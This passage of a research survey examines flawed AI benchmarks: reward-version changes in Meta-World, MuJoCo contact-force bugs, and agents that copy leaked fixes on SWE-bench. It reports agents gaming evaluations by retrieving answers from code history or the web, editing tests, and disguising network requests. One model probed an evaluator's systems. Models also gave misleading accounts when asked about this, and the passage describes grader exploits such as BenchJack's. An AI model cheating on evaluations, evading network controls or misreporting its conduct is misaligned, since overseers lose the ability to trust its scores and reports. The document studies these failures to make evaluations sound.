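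| Method on MT10 | Published success rate | Rerun with V1 rewards | Rerun with V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% (V1) | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% (V2) | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% (V2) | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published comparison, MOORE beat Soft Modularization by 16.9 points, but the Soft Modularization score came from V1 and the MOORE score from V2. When both methods trained on the same version, Soft Modularization was ahead by 10 points on V1 and 1.7 points on V2.

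Soft Modularization went from 16.9 points behind MOORE to 1.7 ahead, a swing of 18.6 points, mostly because of the reward version. Moving Soft Modularization to V2 raised its score by 13.1 points over the published figure. The other 5.5 points come from MOORE, which scored lower in the rerun than in its own paper, even though both runs used V2. If MOORE's original score is right, its lead shrinks to 3.8 points. With ten seeds, a gap of 1.7 points is too small to show that Soft Modularization is better.

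The result on MT50 is less clear because two tables in *Meta-World+* give different scores for MOORE. Soft Modularization scored 65.8% on V2. One table gives MOORE 65.3%, which would be a tie, and the other gives 72.0%, which is close to the published 72.9% and would put MOORE about six points ahead.

The robot arms did succeed more often after training on V2, and the test for success is separate from the reward, so these scores don't contain false passes. The error was crediting a network design with an improvement that came mostly from an easier training signal. McLean and colleagues suggest that V2 is easier because its rewards differ less in scale from task to task. The agents learn by predicting future reward, which is harder when the scales vary widely. In their tests, the prediction errors were much lower on V2.

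The reward change also affected some methods far more than others. On MT10, it raised Soft Modularization's score by 13.5 points, MOORE's by 21.8 and PaCo's by 47.4. For MAML, an algorithm that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Researchers therefore can't convert old scores to the new version by adding a constant.

Some researchers had noticed the problem years earlier. In an appendix to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues explained that their baselines differed from the original Meta-World results because the developers had rewritten the rewards, and they linked to the code change. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the same explanation for why its scores were lower than those of an earlier study that had used version 1. In that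 case, scores were lower on the newer version, but its state space was also three times larger, so the rewards may not have been the cause.

At least one older result may be impossible to check. PCGrad, a method for resolving conflicts between tasks during training, had a published score of 90% on MT10, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5% with V1 rewards. They think the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. Their new release lets users choose V1 or V2, and they recommend that researchers rerun rival methods instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

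### Missing contact forces in the MuJoCo tasks

Meta-World's rewards changed in the benchmark's own code. The standard MuJoCo tasks, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, changed because of an update to their physics engine. Researchers run these tasks through OpenAI's Gym library or its successor, Gymnasium. Each task has a version suffix, from v0 in 2016 to the current v5.

Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run forward. In versions 2 and 3, its observations contained 111 numbers: 27 described its position and movement, and 84 described contact forces, such as the ground pushing against its feet. In June 2019, a user called pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 force values were always zero, even though the robot was standing on the ground. A reply traced the fault to MuJoCo 2.0, which no longer ran the function that calculates these forces unless a program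 called it, and Gym's code did not call it.

The robot lost information, and its reward also changed. Ant's reward normally subtracts a small *contact cost* for hard impacts, but with the forces at zero, this cost was also zero. The largest possible effect can be calculated from the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the task, *Ant*. The task limits each force to between −1 and 1, squares it and multiplies it by 0.0005. Six of the 84 forces belong to the fixed ground and are always zero, so the cost is at most 78 × 0.0005, or 0.039 points per step. Removing it can therefore raise the return by at most 39 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Good agents earn several thousand points, so the direct inflation is around 1%. The missing information could have a larger effect on learning, in either direction.

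Users who discussed the fault disagreed about how much it mattered. One argued that comparisons between methods were still valid if both ran under the same conditions, and that having less information might even make the task harder. Another worried that one algorithm might do better under MuJoCo 2.0 and its rival under MuJoCo 1.5. The Meta-World results suggest that this worry was reasonable, since the same change can help one method much more than another.

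The suffix in a task's name does not show whether a result has the fault, because Ant-v3 could run on either version of MuJoCo. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned that results with MuJoCo 2.0 were not comparable with earlier work, and used MuJoCo 1.5. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that many papers did not even state the version of the task. In February 2022 a user called JamesKCS was still asking about the zero forces, because the installation instructions now specified a MuJoCo version that had the fault.

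A second change also did not update the version label. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Humanoid*, Gym 0.21 slightly altered the task's simulated humanoid robot. Training results from before and after that release are not comparable, even if both are labeled Humanoid-v3.

Version 4 of the tasks led to another mistake. Gym's *0.24.0* release notes reported that Ant performed significantly worse with contact forces switched on, and Gym's developers left them off by default. In December 2022 another developer pointed out that the two sets of runs had used different reward functions, because only the runs with contact forces had the contact cost deducted from their rewards. The developer responsible agreed that the original justification was wrong, according to Lightrun's copy of the discussion, *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*. Under the default settings,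 the contact cost alone can explain a drop of at most 39 points, but it may also have changed how the agents learned to walk.

The default version of Ant has therefore changed several times:

| Version | Numbers observed | Contact forces | Contact cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111 | Real | Yes |
| v2 and v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 111 | Always zero | Always zero |
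| v4 | 27 | Left out | Left out |
| v5 | 105 | Real | Yes |

*Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of the current version, lists other repairs. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the left foot had more than twice the friction of the right (1.9 against 0.9). Someone watching the robot walk probably wouldn't notice the difference, and an agent could learn a gait suited to it. Several tasks also rewarded the robot for being upright on the step in which it fell. The episode normally ends then, so the error added at most one undeserved reward per episode, worth 1 point in Ant and 5 in Humanoid.

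Little direct evidence shows how much the v5 repairs change scores. The Farama Foundation reports that removing observations that were always zero made training 5% to 7% faster in computing time. It also says that agents learn faster now that a fallen robot no longer earns the reward for being upright, but it refers readers to developer discussions for the size of the effect.

Both versions are still in use. *CARE-VI* (2026) reports an average of 4,306 points for TD3, a standard algorithm, on Ant-v4, where the agent observes 27 numbers. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports 2,625 for its own method on Ant-v5 and 1,115 for PPO. The algorithms also differ, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the change of version. Comparisons within each paper avoid this problem because the methods ran on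 the same version, but the results may not hold on another version. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared variants of Hopper and found that the choice of variant could drastically change which algorithms looked good.

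## Evidence from the logs of agent evaluations

Logs of real evaluations can show how often agents find and use faults on their own, which experiments with planted faults can't. When a language model works on a task, the harness usually saves a *transcript* of every message, action and result, and a reviewer can read it later to see how the agent passed. Much of this evidence concerns one kind of fault, which is that software-repair benchmarks often leave the original repair where the agent can find it.

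### Fixes left in the code history

The tasks in SWE-bench are faults that programmers have already fixed. On GitHub, a website that hosts open-source software, users report a fault as an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a fix, often with new tests. The benchmark gives the agent the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds of test. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, and others pass both times and are used to check that the agent has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified, a version that human reviewers screened, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to the research group Epoch AI.

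Each task runs in a *container*, a package that holds the code and everything it needs to run. The SWE-bench containers also held each project's git history, which normally includes every saved version. Rewinding the files to an earlier date does not delete the later versions, so an agent that searched the full history could find the change that fixed its issue, copy it and pass.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to a 2025 post by the GitHub user jacobkahn. In one transcript, a model noted that later versions of the testing tool pytest had already fixed the fault and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

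In an online discussion, a member of the SWE-bench team called the leak "a classic bug". The team had written code to remove the later history and thought it worked, but it missed some. The team released corrected containers and said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A reader objected that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts, so this estimate was weak when the team gave it. Team members had read many transcripts without noticing the problem. They thought that only more recent models had begun to use the leak, which would fit the pattern of stronger agents finding bugs that weaker ones miss.

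Not everyone who had copied the old containers received the correction. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models from early 2026, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a technology blog, they had used outdated containers in which the model could see later changes. They retested it in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which also appears in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026). The difference is 26 of the 500 tasks. Scores also vary by chance between runs of the same model, so the leak may not account for all 26. Outsiders could find the cause quickly because the developers had published their transcripts.

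Other teams found the same fault. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks through the code history or web searches. The Laguna developers removed the history, reviewed their runs and found no significant exploitation. As late as November 2026, *Maco-RL* (2026) reported that models were retrieving fixes from the history in SWE-bench Verified runs.

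### Two government reviews

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for passes of this kind. Hamin and Edelman give the results for three benchmarks in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a *flag*. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a server through a particular known weakness.

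| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server by some other means | 4.8% |

These averages combine models and tasks with very different rates. In the SWE-bench evaluation, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. CAISI found two successful lookups, both by OpenAI's o3 (0.4% of its runs), and five passes without a real fix, all by OpenAI's o4-mini (1.0%). On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3 for the other. The CVE-Bench figure covers only 15 tasks, and more than one model found the loopholes in several of them, so it mostly measures the faults in those tasks.

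For CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript, along with the known solution and a list of behaviours to look for. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. Human reviewers then checked every successful case, so few of the reported cases should be wrong. They could not check cases the models missed, so CAISI calls its rates lower bounds.

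CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, but no guess worked. Some models edited the SWE-bench tests, but this also failed because the harness restores the tests before grading. Opus 4 looked at later changes in the code history on some tasks, but CAISI found no run in which it read the actual fix.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. An attempt is any action that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid, such as searching for a solution online or attacking the machine that runs the test. The researchers used a language model to flag attempts in the transcripts and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model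 tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences between the three GPT models may be due to chance.

AISI's rates are far higher than most of CAISI's, but that doesn't mean newer models inflate their scores more. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has raised any of its published scores. Its rates also showed no clear trend with capability among the models it tested. In the most extreme case, AISI staff had misconfigured a task and made it impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into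 AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

### Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro

Lower bounds from transcripts don't measure how much a leak adds to a score. Measuring that requires closing the leak and running the same model again. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own coding model, did this in 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks and often requires changes to several files. Users had reported that the benchmark's containers also held later code history.

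In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit in which an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max without seeing whether each run had passed. The agent concluded that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the code history in 9%. Among successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix in 63%.

For the rerun, Cursor removed the history before the agent started and restored it only for grading. It also blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point.

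Both restrictions were introduced together, so the scores don't separate their effects. The audit suggests that the web was the more important route, at least for Opus. Blocking it may also have kept the agents from legitimate help, such as documentation, so part of the drop may be unrelated to copied fixes. But the approved package sites could still leak some answers. CAISI had found o3 installing a newer version of a library and reading the repaired code there. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

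Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that the company does not consider that model's standard score reliable. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent, so the rerun is stronger evidence than the 63% figure.

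Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, found a similar effect. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub word for word on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes amount to 15.6% of the benchmark's tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark that closed the leaks, after which one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Chance would produce some changes in both directions, so the imbalance is good evidence that most of the losses were not due to chance.

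### Copied passes and inflated scores

Opus 4.8 Max could probably have solved unaided about three quarters of the tasks it passed by retrieving fixes. If 63% of the passes behind its 87.1% score came from retrieved fixes, as reported in the audit, copying accounted for about 55 points. The score fell by only 14.1 points in the rerun without the fixes. Scale AI's figures suggest a similar share, 237 of 351, or 68%.

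The effect of copying on a score is therefore:

points gained = share of tasks with a copied pass × share of those the agent would otherwise have failed

For Opus 4.8 Max, this is roughly 55% × 26%, or 14 points. Subtracting every copied pass would lower its score to 32%, compared with the 73.0% it reached under the stricter rules. A transcript can show that the agent copied a fix, but not whether it could have passed without copying.

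Some of the lost passes may not reflect a lack of skill either. Scale AI's review of SWE-bench Pro found many tasks whose hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. An agent that follows the instructions may fail a task that it would have passed by copying the original fix. Closing the leak without repairing these tests can therefore make such an agent look less capable than it is.

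### Why one leak helps some models more

Both terms in the formula vary between models. An agent that never looks for the leaked fix gains nothing, while a weak agent that often looks for it gains the most, because it would otherwise fail more of the tasks. An agent that copied on 55% of tasks and would otherwise have failed half of those would gain 27.5 points, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8 Max.

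Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, show how this affects a ranking. The label in brackets is the model's effort setting.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.80 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |

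The shared leak raised some models' scores more than others'. Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but 4.5 points behind in the strict one. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access that the strict harness removed.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences. The Scale AI team reviewed 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious actions, a language model then judged each pass, and a second model challenged the verdict. The reviewers counted a pass as a violation only if they had evidence that the agent deliberately used a specific exploit and that the exploit was linked to the grade. They separately labelled other undeserved passes, such as those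 where the grader accepted incomplete work.

The counts below are for samples of tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's had different samples.

| Model | Tasks | Tasks passed | Passed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 |
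| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 |

On 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, the share with a rule violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. The true rise may have been larger, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and a task counted if any passing attempt broke the rules. Violations fell with the two newest models, mostly because they searched the code history less often.

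Luo and colleagues do not credit this reversal to better training, because they had not standardised the test conditions, and some models may have had no access to the history or the internet. Their results describe particular sets of runs and can't serve as a general measure of how often each model cheats. The rate of cheating depends as much on the opportunities a benchmark offers as on the model. On MCP Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools, no model had a violation on more than 4% of the matched tasks.

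The violations could still have a large effect on a comparison between models. Fable 5 passed 74% of its tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 51%. Excluding passes with violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes (19%) and Fable 5.1 with 32 (46%), but this treats every copied task as one that the model could not have solved unaided. If both models would have solved 68% of the copied tasks unaided, as in Scale AI's rerun, the scores would be about 56% and 50%. Fable 5's lead would then shrink from 23 points to 6 or 7, and a gap of that size on 70 tasks could easily be due to chance.

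### Whether looking up a fix is a skill

Some programmers who discussed the 2025 leak saw nothing wrong with what the agents had done, because developers search code histories and the web every day, and it makes sense to check for an existing fix before spending hours on a fault. The agents often had no instructions against doing so. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's prompts for Cybench had not told models to avoid online walkthroughs.

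This is a fair defence of the agents, but it does not make the score valid. People use a SWE-bench result to judge how well an agent will repair faults that nobody has fixed yet, and those faults have no later version to find. Cursor's rerun also shows that an agent's ability to find a fix can be a poor guide to its ability to write one. With the leak closed, Composer 2.5 dropped below a model that it had appeared to beat, whereas the ranking would have stayed roughly the same if the two abilities were closely related.

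Looking up an existing fix is useful in other work. When a program fails because of an outdated library, installing the release that fixed the problem is often better than rewriting the library by hand. A benchmark can test this skill by including search in some tasks and reporting those results separately. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the web and the history open for this reason.

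A complete ban on internet access can also make a model look less capable than it is. In its cybersecurity tests, CAISI saw agents go online to install packages, read documentation and use a public database of factored numbers, all of which a human expert would do. It now runs its coding evaluations offline but allows package installation and selected sites in its cybersecurity evaluations. CAISI also rewrote its CVE-Bench prompt. The old prompt forbade models to look up additional details of the weakness, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target program's source code. The new prompt permits that download and states that crashing the server by some other method counts as a failure.

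### Repairs that left another route open

Even after the later history is removed, an agent with network access can still download the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of OpenSWE, a set of software tasks for training agents, after its developers had cleaned the history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. In another set of training tasks, 11 of the 19 runs that earned full reward had used the network to get the answer. Some of these environments could not simply be taken offline, because the set-up had to download software.

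Luo and colleagues followed three repairs closely. In one task, agents had to build a computer model of an industrial robot, and three language models each found a published description of it in a different place online. Blocking those addresses would have left others available, so the team cut off all access to the outside network. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, and the reviewers judged that pass legitimate.

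Another repair removed a fix from the code history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The original exploit no longer worked, so the repair looked complete. The team then ran new agents on the task, and one of seven attempts found the copy. After the team deleted it, none of the next attempts reached the protected material. Three repaired tasks are too few to say how often repairs fail, but this case shows why replaying an old exploit is not enough to test a repair.

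Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro, removing the fixes from the project histories and blocking all network access except to the language model that drives the agent. When the network was open, 32 of 642 runs by Anthropic's Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the project that the task came from. In a run with the network closed, a Gemini model disguised a request for software as traffic to the language model, but the network block stopped it.

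Some agents could not download a library they needed, so they built a fake one and placed it outside the code they submitted. Their work passed in the container they had been using but failed when the harness applied the submission to a clean copy, which lacked the fake library. The revised benchmark therefore grades every submission in a fresh container.

Under these conditions, and with many of the tasks repaired, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the benchmark and Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. The strongest models can now score highly without the leak, although they may be reproducing some fixes from their training data.

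### What log review misses

The clearest gap in this evidence is that logs can fail to reveal memorised fixes. An agent that remembers a fix has no reason to search for it, so its transcript can look like that of an agent that worked out the fix itself.

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. CAISI started its review with known exploits and added a general category for anything else. Its reviewing models became more reliable once they had the intended solution for comparison. An unfamiliar exploit is harder to recognise, especially if each step looks like ordinary work. The SWE-bench team read many transcripts but learned of the history leak from someone else.

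When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, their answers did not reliably disclose it, and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of the cases that AISI classed as cheating, because when to write out reasoning is left to the model. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. A review that relies on stated intentions will therefore miss many cases. The Scale AI team required evidence of a deliberate choice, so its violation counts are probably conservative.

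People can disagree about a pass even when they have the complete transcript. Two members of the Scale AI team independently labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 34 when they had to decide only whether the pass was earned. One was consistently stricter than the other. The automatic reviewers matched the more detailed label in all 31 cases where the two people agreed on it, but this is little evidence of how well the reviewers handle cases that people found hard.

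Most published scores come without transcripts, so outsiders cannot review the runs behind them. The SWE-bench leaderboard is an exception, and its public logs let people check the effect of the history leak afterwards. The logs also helped CAISI, which had found no clear preferred setting for internet access in the benchmark's documentation. It learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been allowing access.

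## Audits of benchmark tasks and graders

An auditor reads a benchmark's tasks, harness and grader to look for faults, then tests them, for instance by submitting an empty or deliberately wrong answer to see whether it passes. An audit can therefore find ways to earn points without the ability being measured, including ones that no agent has tried and that a review of agent logs would miss.

### Two conditions for a valid pass

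In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned such reviews into a list of questions, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent did the task. A hole in the maze wall breaks task validity because the agent can reach the goal without navigating. An impossible task also breaks it, because even an agent with the ability fails. A grader breaks outcome validity if it counts a crashed episode as a success or rejects a correct answer.

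The team surveyed benchmarks that major AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at academic conferences, and assessed ten of them closely. Seven broke task validity, seven broke outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The ten were popular, open-source benchmarks chosen to cover a range of abilities, so these proportions may not hold for benchmarks in general. The team ran experiments to estimate the size of the newly found faults:

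| Benchmark | Fault | Reported misestimate |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes some tasks by doing nothing | 38% too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent also passes by listing all the data | 40% too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | Up to 100% too high |
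| KernelBench | Too little variety in the test inputs | About 31% too high for correctness |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28% too low |

In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative who must follow company rules. It should refuse some requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and for these tasks the grader mainly checks that the database has not changed. A *null agent*, a dummy that does nothing useful, therefore passes them. It scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. A second dummy replied with the whole database, so it also passed where the grader only searched the reply for a required piece of text. It scored 9.6% on the retail tasks and 40% on the airline tasks.

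The 38% is closer to an upper limit on what this fault can add to a score, though Zhu and colleagues call it an overestimate of performance. An agent that reads the rules and correctly refuses a request also leaves the database unchanged, and it deserves to pass. The grader also passes an agent that does nothing, so a score of 35% alone is no evidence that an agent can handle airline bookings.

Null agents cost almost nothing to run. One passed 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, and another scored 0%, as it should, on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. Yet of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had a similar published baseline, which used a search engine.

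### Fixes to CVE-Bench

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang repaired their benchmark of attacks on web applications and compared agents' success rates before and after. This let them estimate how much the faults had inflated real agents' scores, which a null agent's score doesn't show.

In a pilot run, an agent based on GPT-4o repeatedly succeeded at one of the more complex tasks, which seemed too good for such a weak model. The agent was supposed to make the target application contact a forbidden server, but it had contacted the server itself, and the grader checked only that the server had been contacted. Fixing this problem affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

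The second fault was in the grading of a type of database attack. The grader checked the database's log for a trace of the attack, but this trace could appear even if the attack had no effect. The new grader requires the agent to extract particular data. This change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the tasks became harder, since an agent that carries out the attack but does not extract the right data now fails too. The figures for both faults are the largest drops the team saw, so the typical inflation was probably smaller.

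### An automated attacker

People must apply a checklist by hand to every benchmark and every new version, and they miss flaws. For example, the checklist team recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified and judged that agents could not reach the correct answers, although the benchmark's containers held the later code history.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated benchmark audits with a system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent (Claude Code in this study) through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs its tasks and calculates scores. It then searches for known types of flaw, using programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way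 and may use only information and actions available to a model under test. The researchers can check the exploit by running it and looking at the score.

The team tested BenchJack on ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total. It earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, where the tasks are more varied, the exploit passed less than 90% of them. The manual checklist had found no vulnerabilities of this kind in three of the nine (SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering).

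Wang and colleagues sort flaws into eight classes. The last column gives the number of benchmarks in which each class was a main reason the exploit worked. Some benchmarks are counted under two classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
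| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer can sway an AI judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts keywords in place of a real answer | 1 |
| Logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
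| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it does not need | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The total is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because one flaw in shared code can matter more than dozens in individual tasks. The total is also weaker evidence than the exploits, which are confirmed by the benchmark's own score, because it depends on what an AI auditor recorded as a separate problem.

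The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits scored almost nothing. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues explain that code changes can do little to fix a benchmark that runs the agent and the grader in the same environment, because the design has to change.

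Three rounds of repair brought the exploitable share below 10% on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The team picked these four benchmarks because the first repair had worked on them, so the result doesn't show how well repair would work on others. A rate of zero means only that this attacker found no further exploit. It doesn't show that the repaired grader still accepts correct work, since a grader that failed every submission would also have a rate of zero. Running a reference solution that ought to pass would catch that problem, and the manual checklist recommends having one for every task.

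### Tests that accept wrong patches

BenchJack's exploits have to be built on purpose, but weak tests can inflate a score even when an agent honestly tries to fix a fault, because an incorrect fix may still pass.

An early measurement comes from Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*. They examined 251 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed all the tests in the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks. The patches came from SWE-agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the original fix:

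| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but the tests passed | 78 | 31% |
| The issue or its comments already contained the solution | 82 | 33% |
| Correct | 91 | 36% |

The paper gives two corrected success rates, 3.97% and 5.49%, against an original 12.47%. The lower rate counts only the 91 correct patches, while the higher one subtracts the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286 successes. The gap between the two corrected rates seems to come from 35 patches that the benchmark had counted as successes but whose logs did not show that every test had passed.

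Both rates exclude patches for issues whose text contains the solution, which is debatable. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that real bug reports often suggest a fix and that many projects ask for one. Counting those patches as successes and excluding only the weak-test cases leaves 173 of the 251, a rate of 7.5%. By this count, weak tests inflated the number of successes by almost half.

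The tests remained weak long after GPT-4 became outdated. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. It used a language model to write stronger tests in two stages. The first stage finds code that the original fix affects but the existing tests never run, and adds tests for it. In the second, the model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

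One task, for example, involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password. The new test also uses other types, such as a number, and it caught 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all 30 agents changed rank.

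The new tests can also reject valid patches. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the original fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the main result, so the estimate that one patch in five is wrong depends partly on the quality of those corrections. Ignoring every rejection on those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 failing patches, or 15.2%.

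The rate also depends on how strict the reviewer is. Some reviewers might accept a patch that handles text passwords properly but not unusual data types, because it does most of what a user would need. But among 100 rejected patches the team read, 47 had errors in their basic logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, so unusual data types were not the main problem.

UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of these patches, or 1%. The patches were the same, so the twentyfold difference comes from the tests, and better tests might reject still more.

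SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests are no better. Yu and colleagues found at least one wrongly accepted patch on 64.7% of a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 50.2% of the 500 Verified tasks. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified set includes some that no agent had passed, which therefore couldn't have a wrongly accepted patch.

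### Correct work marked wrong

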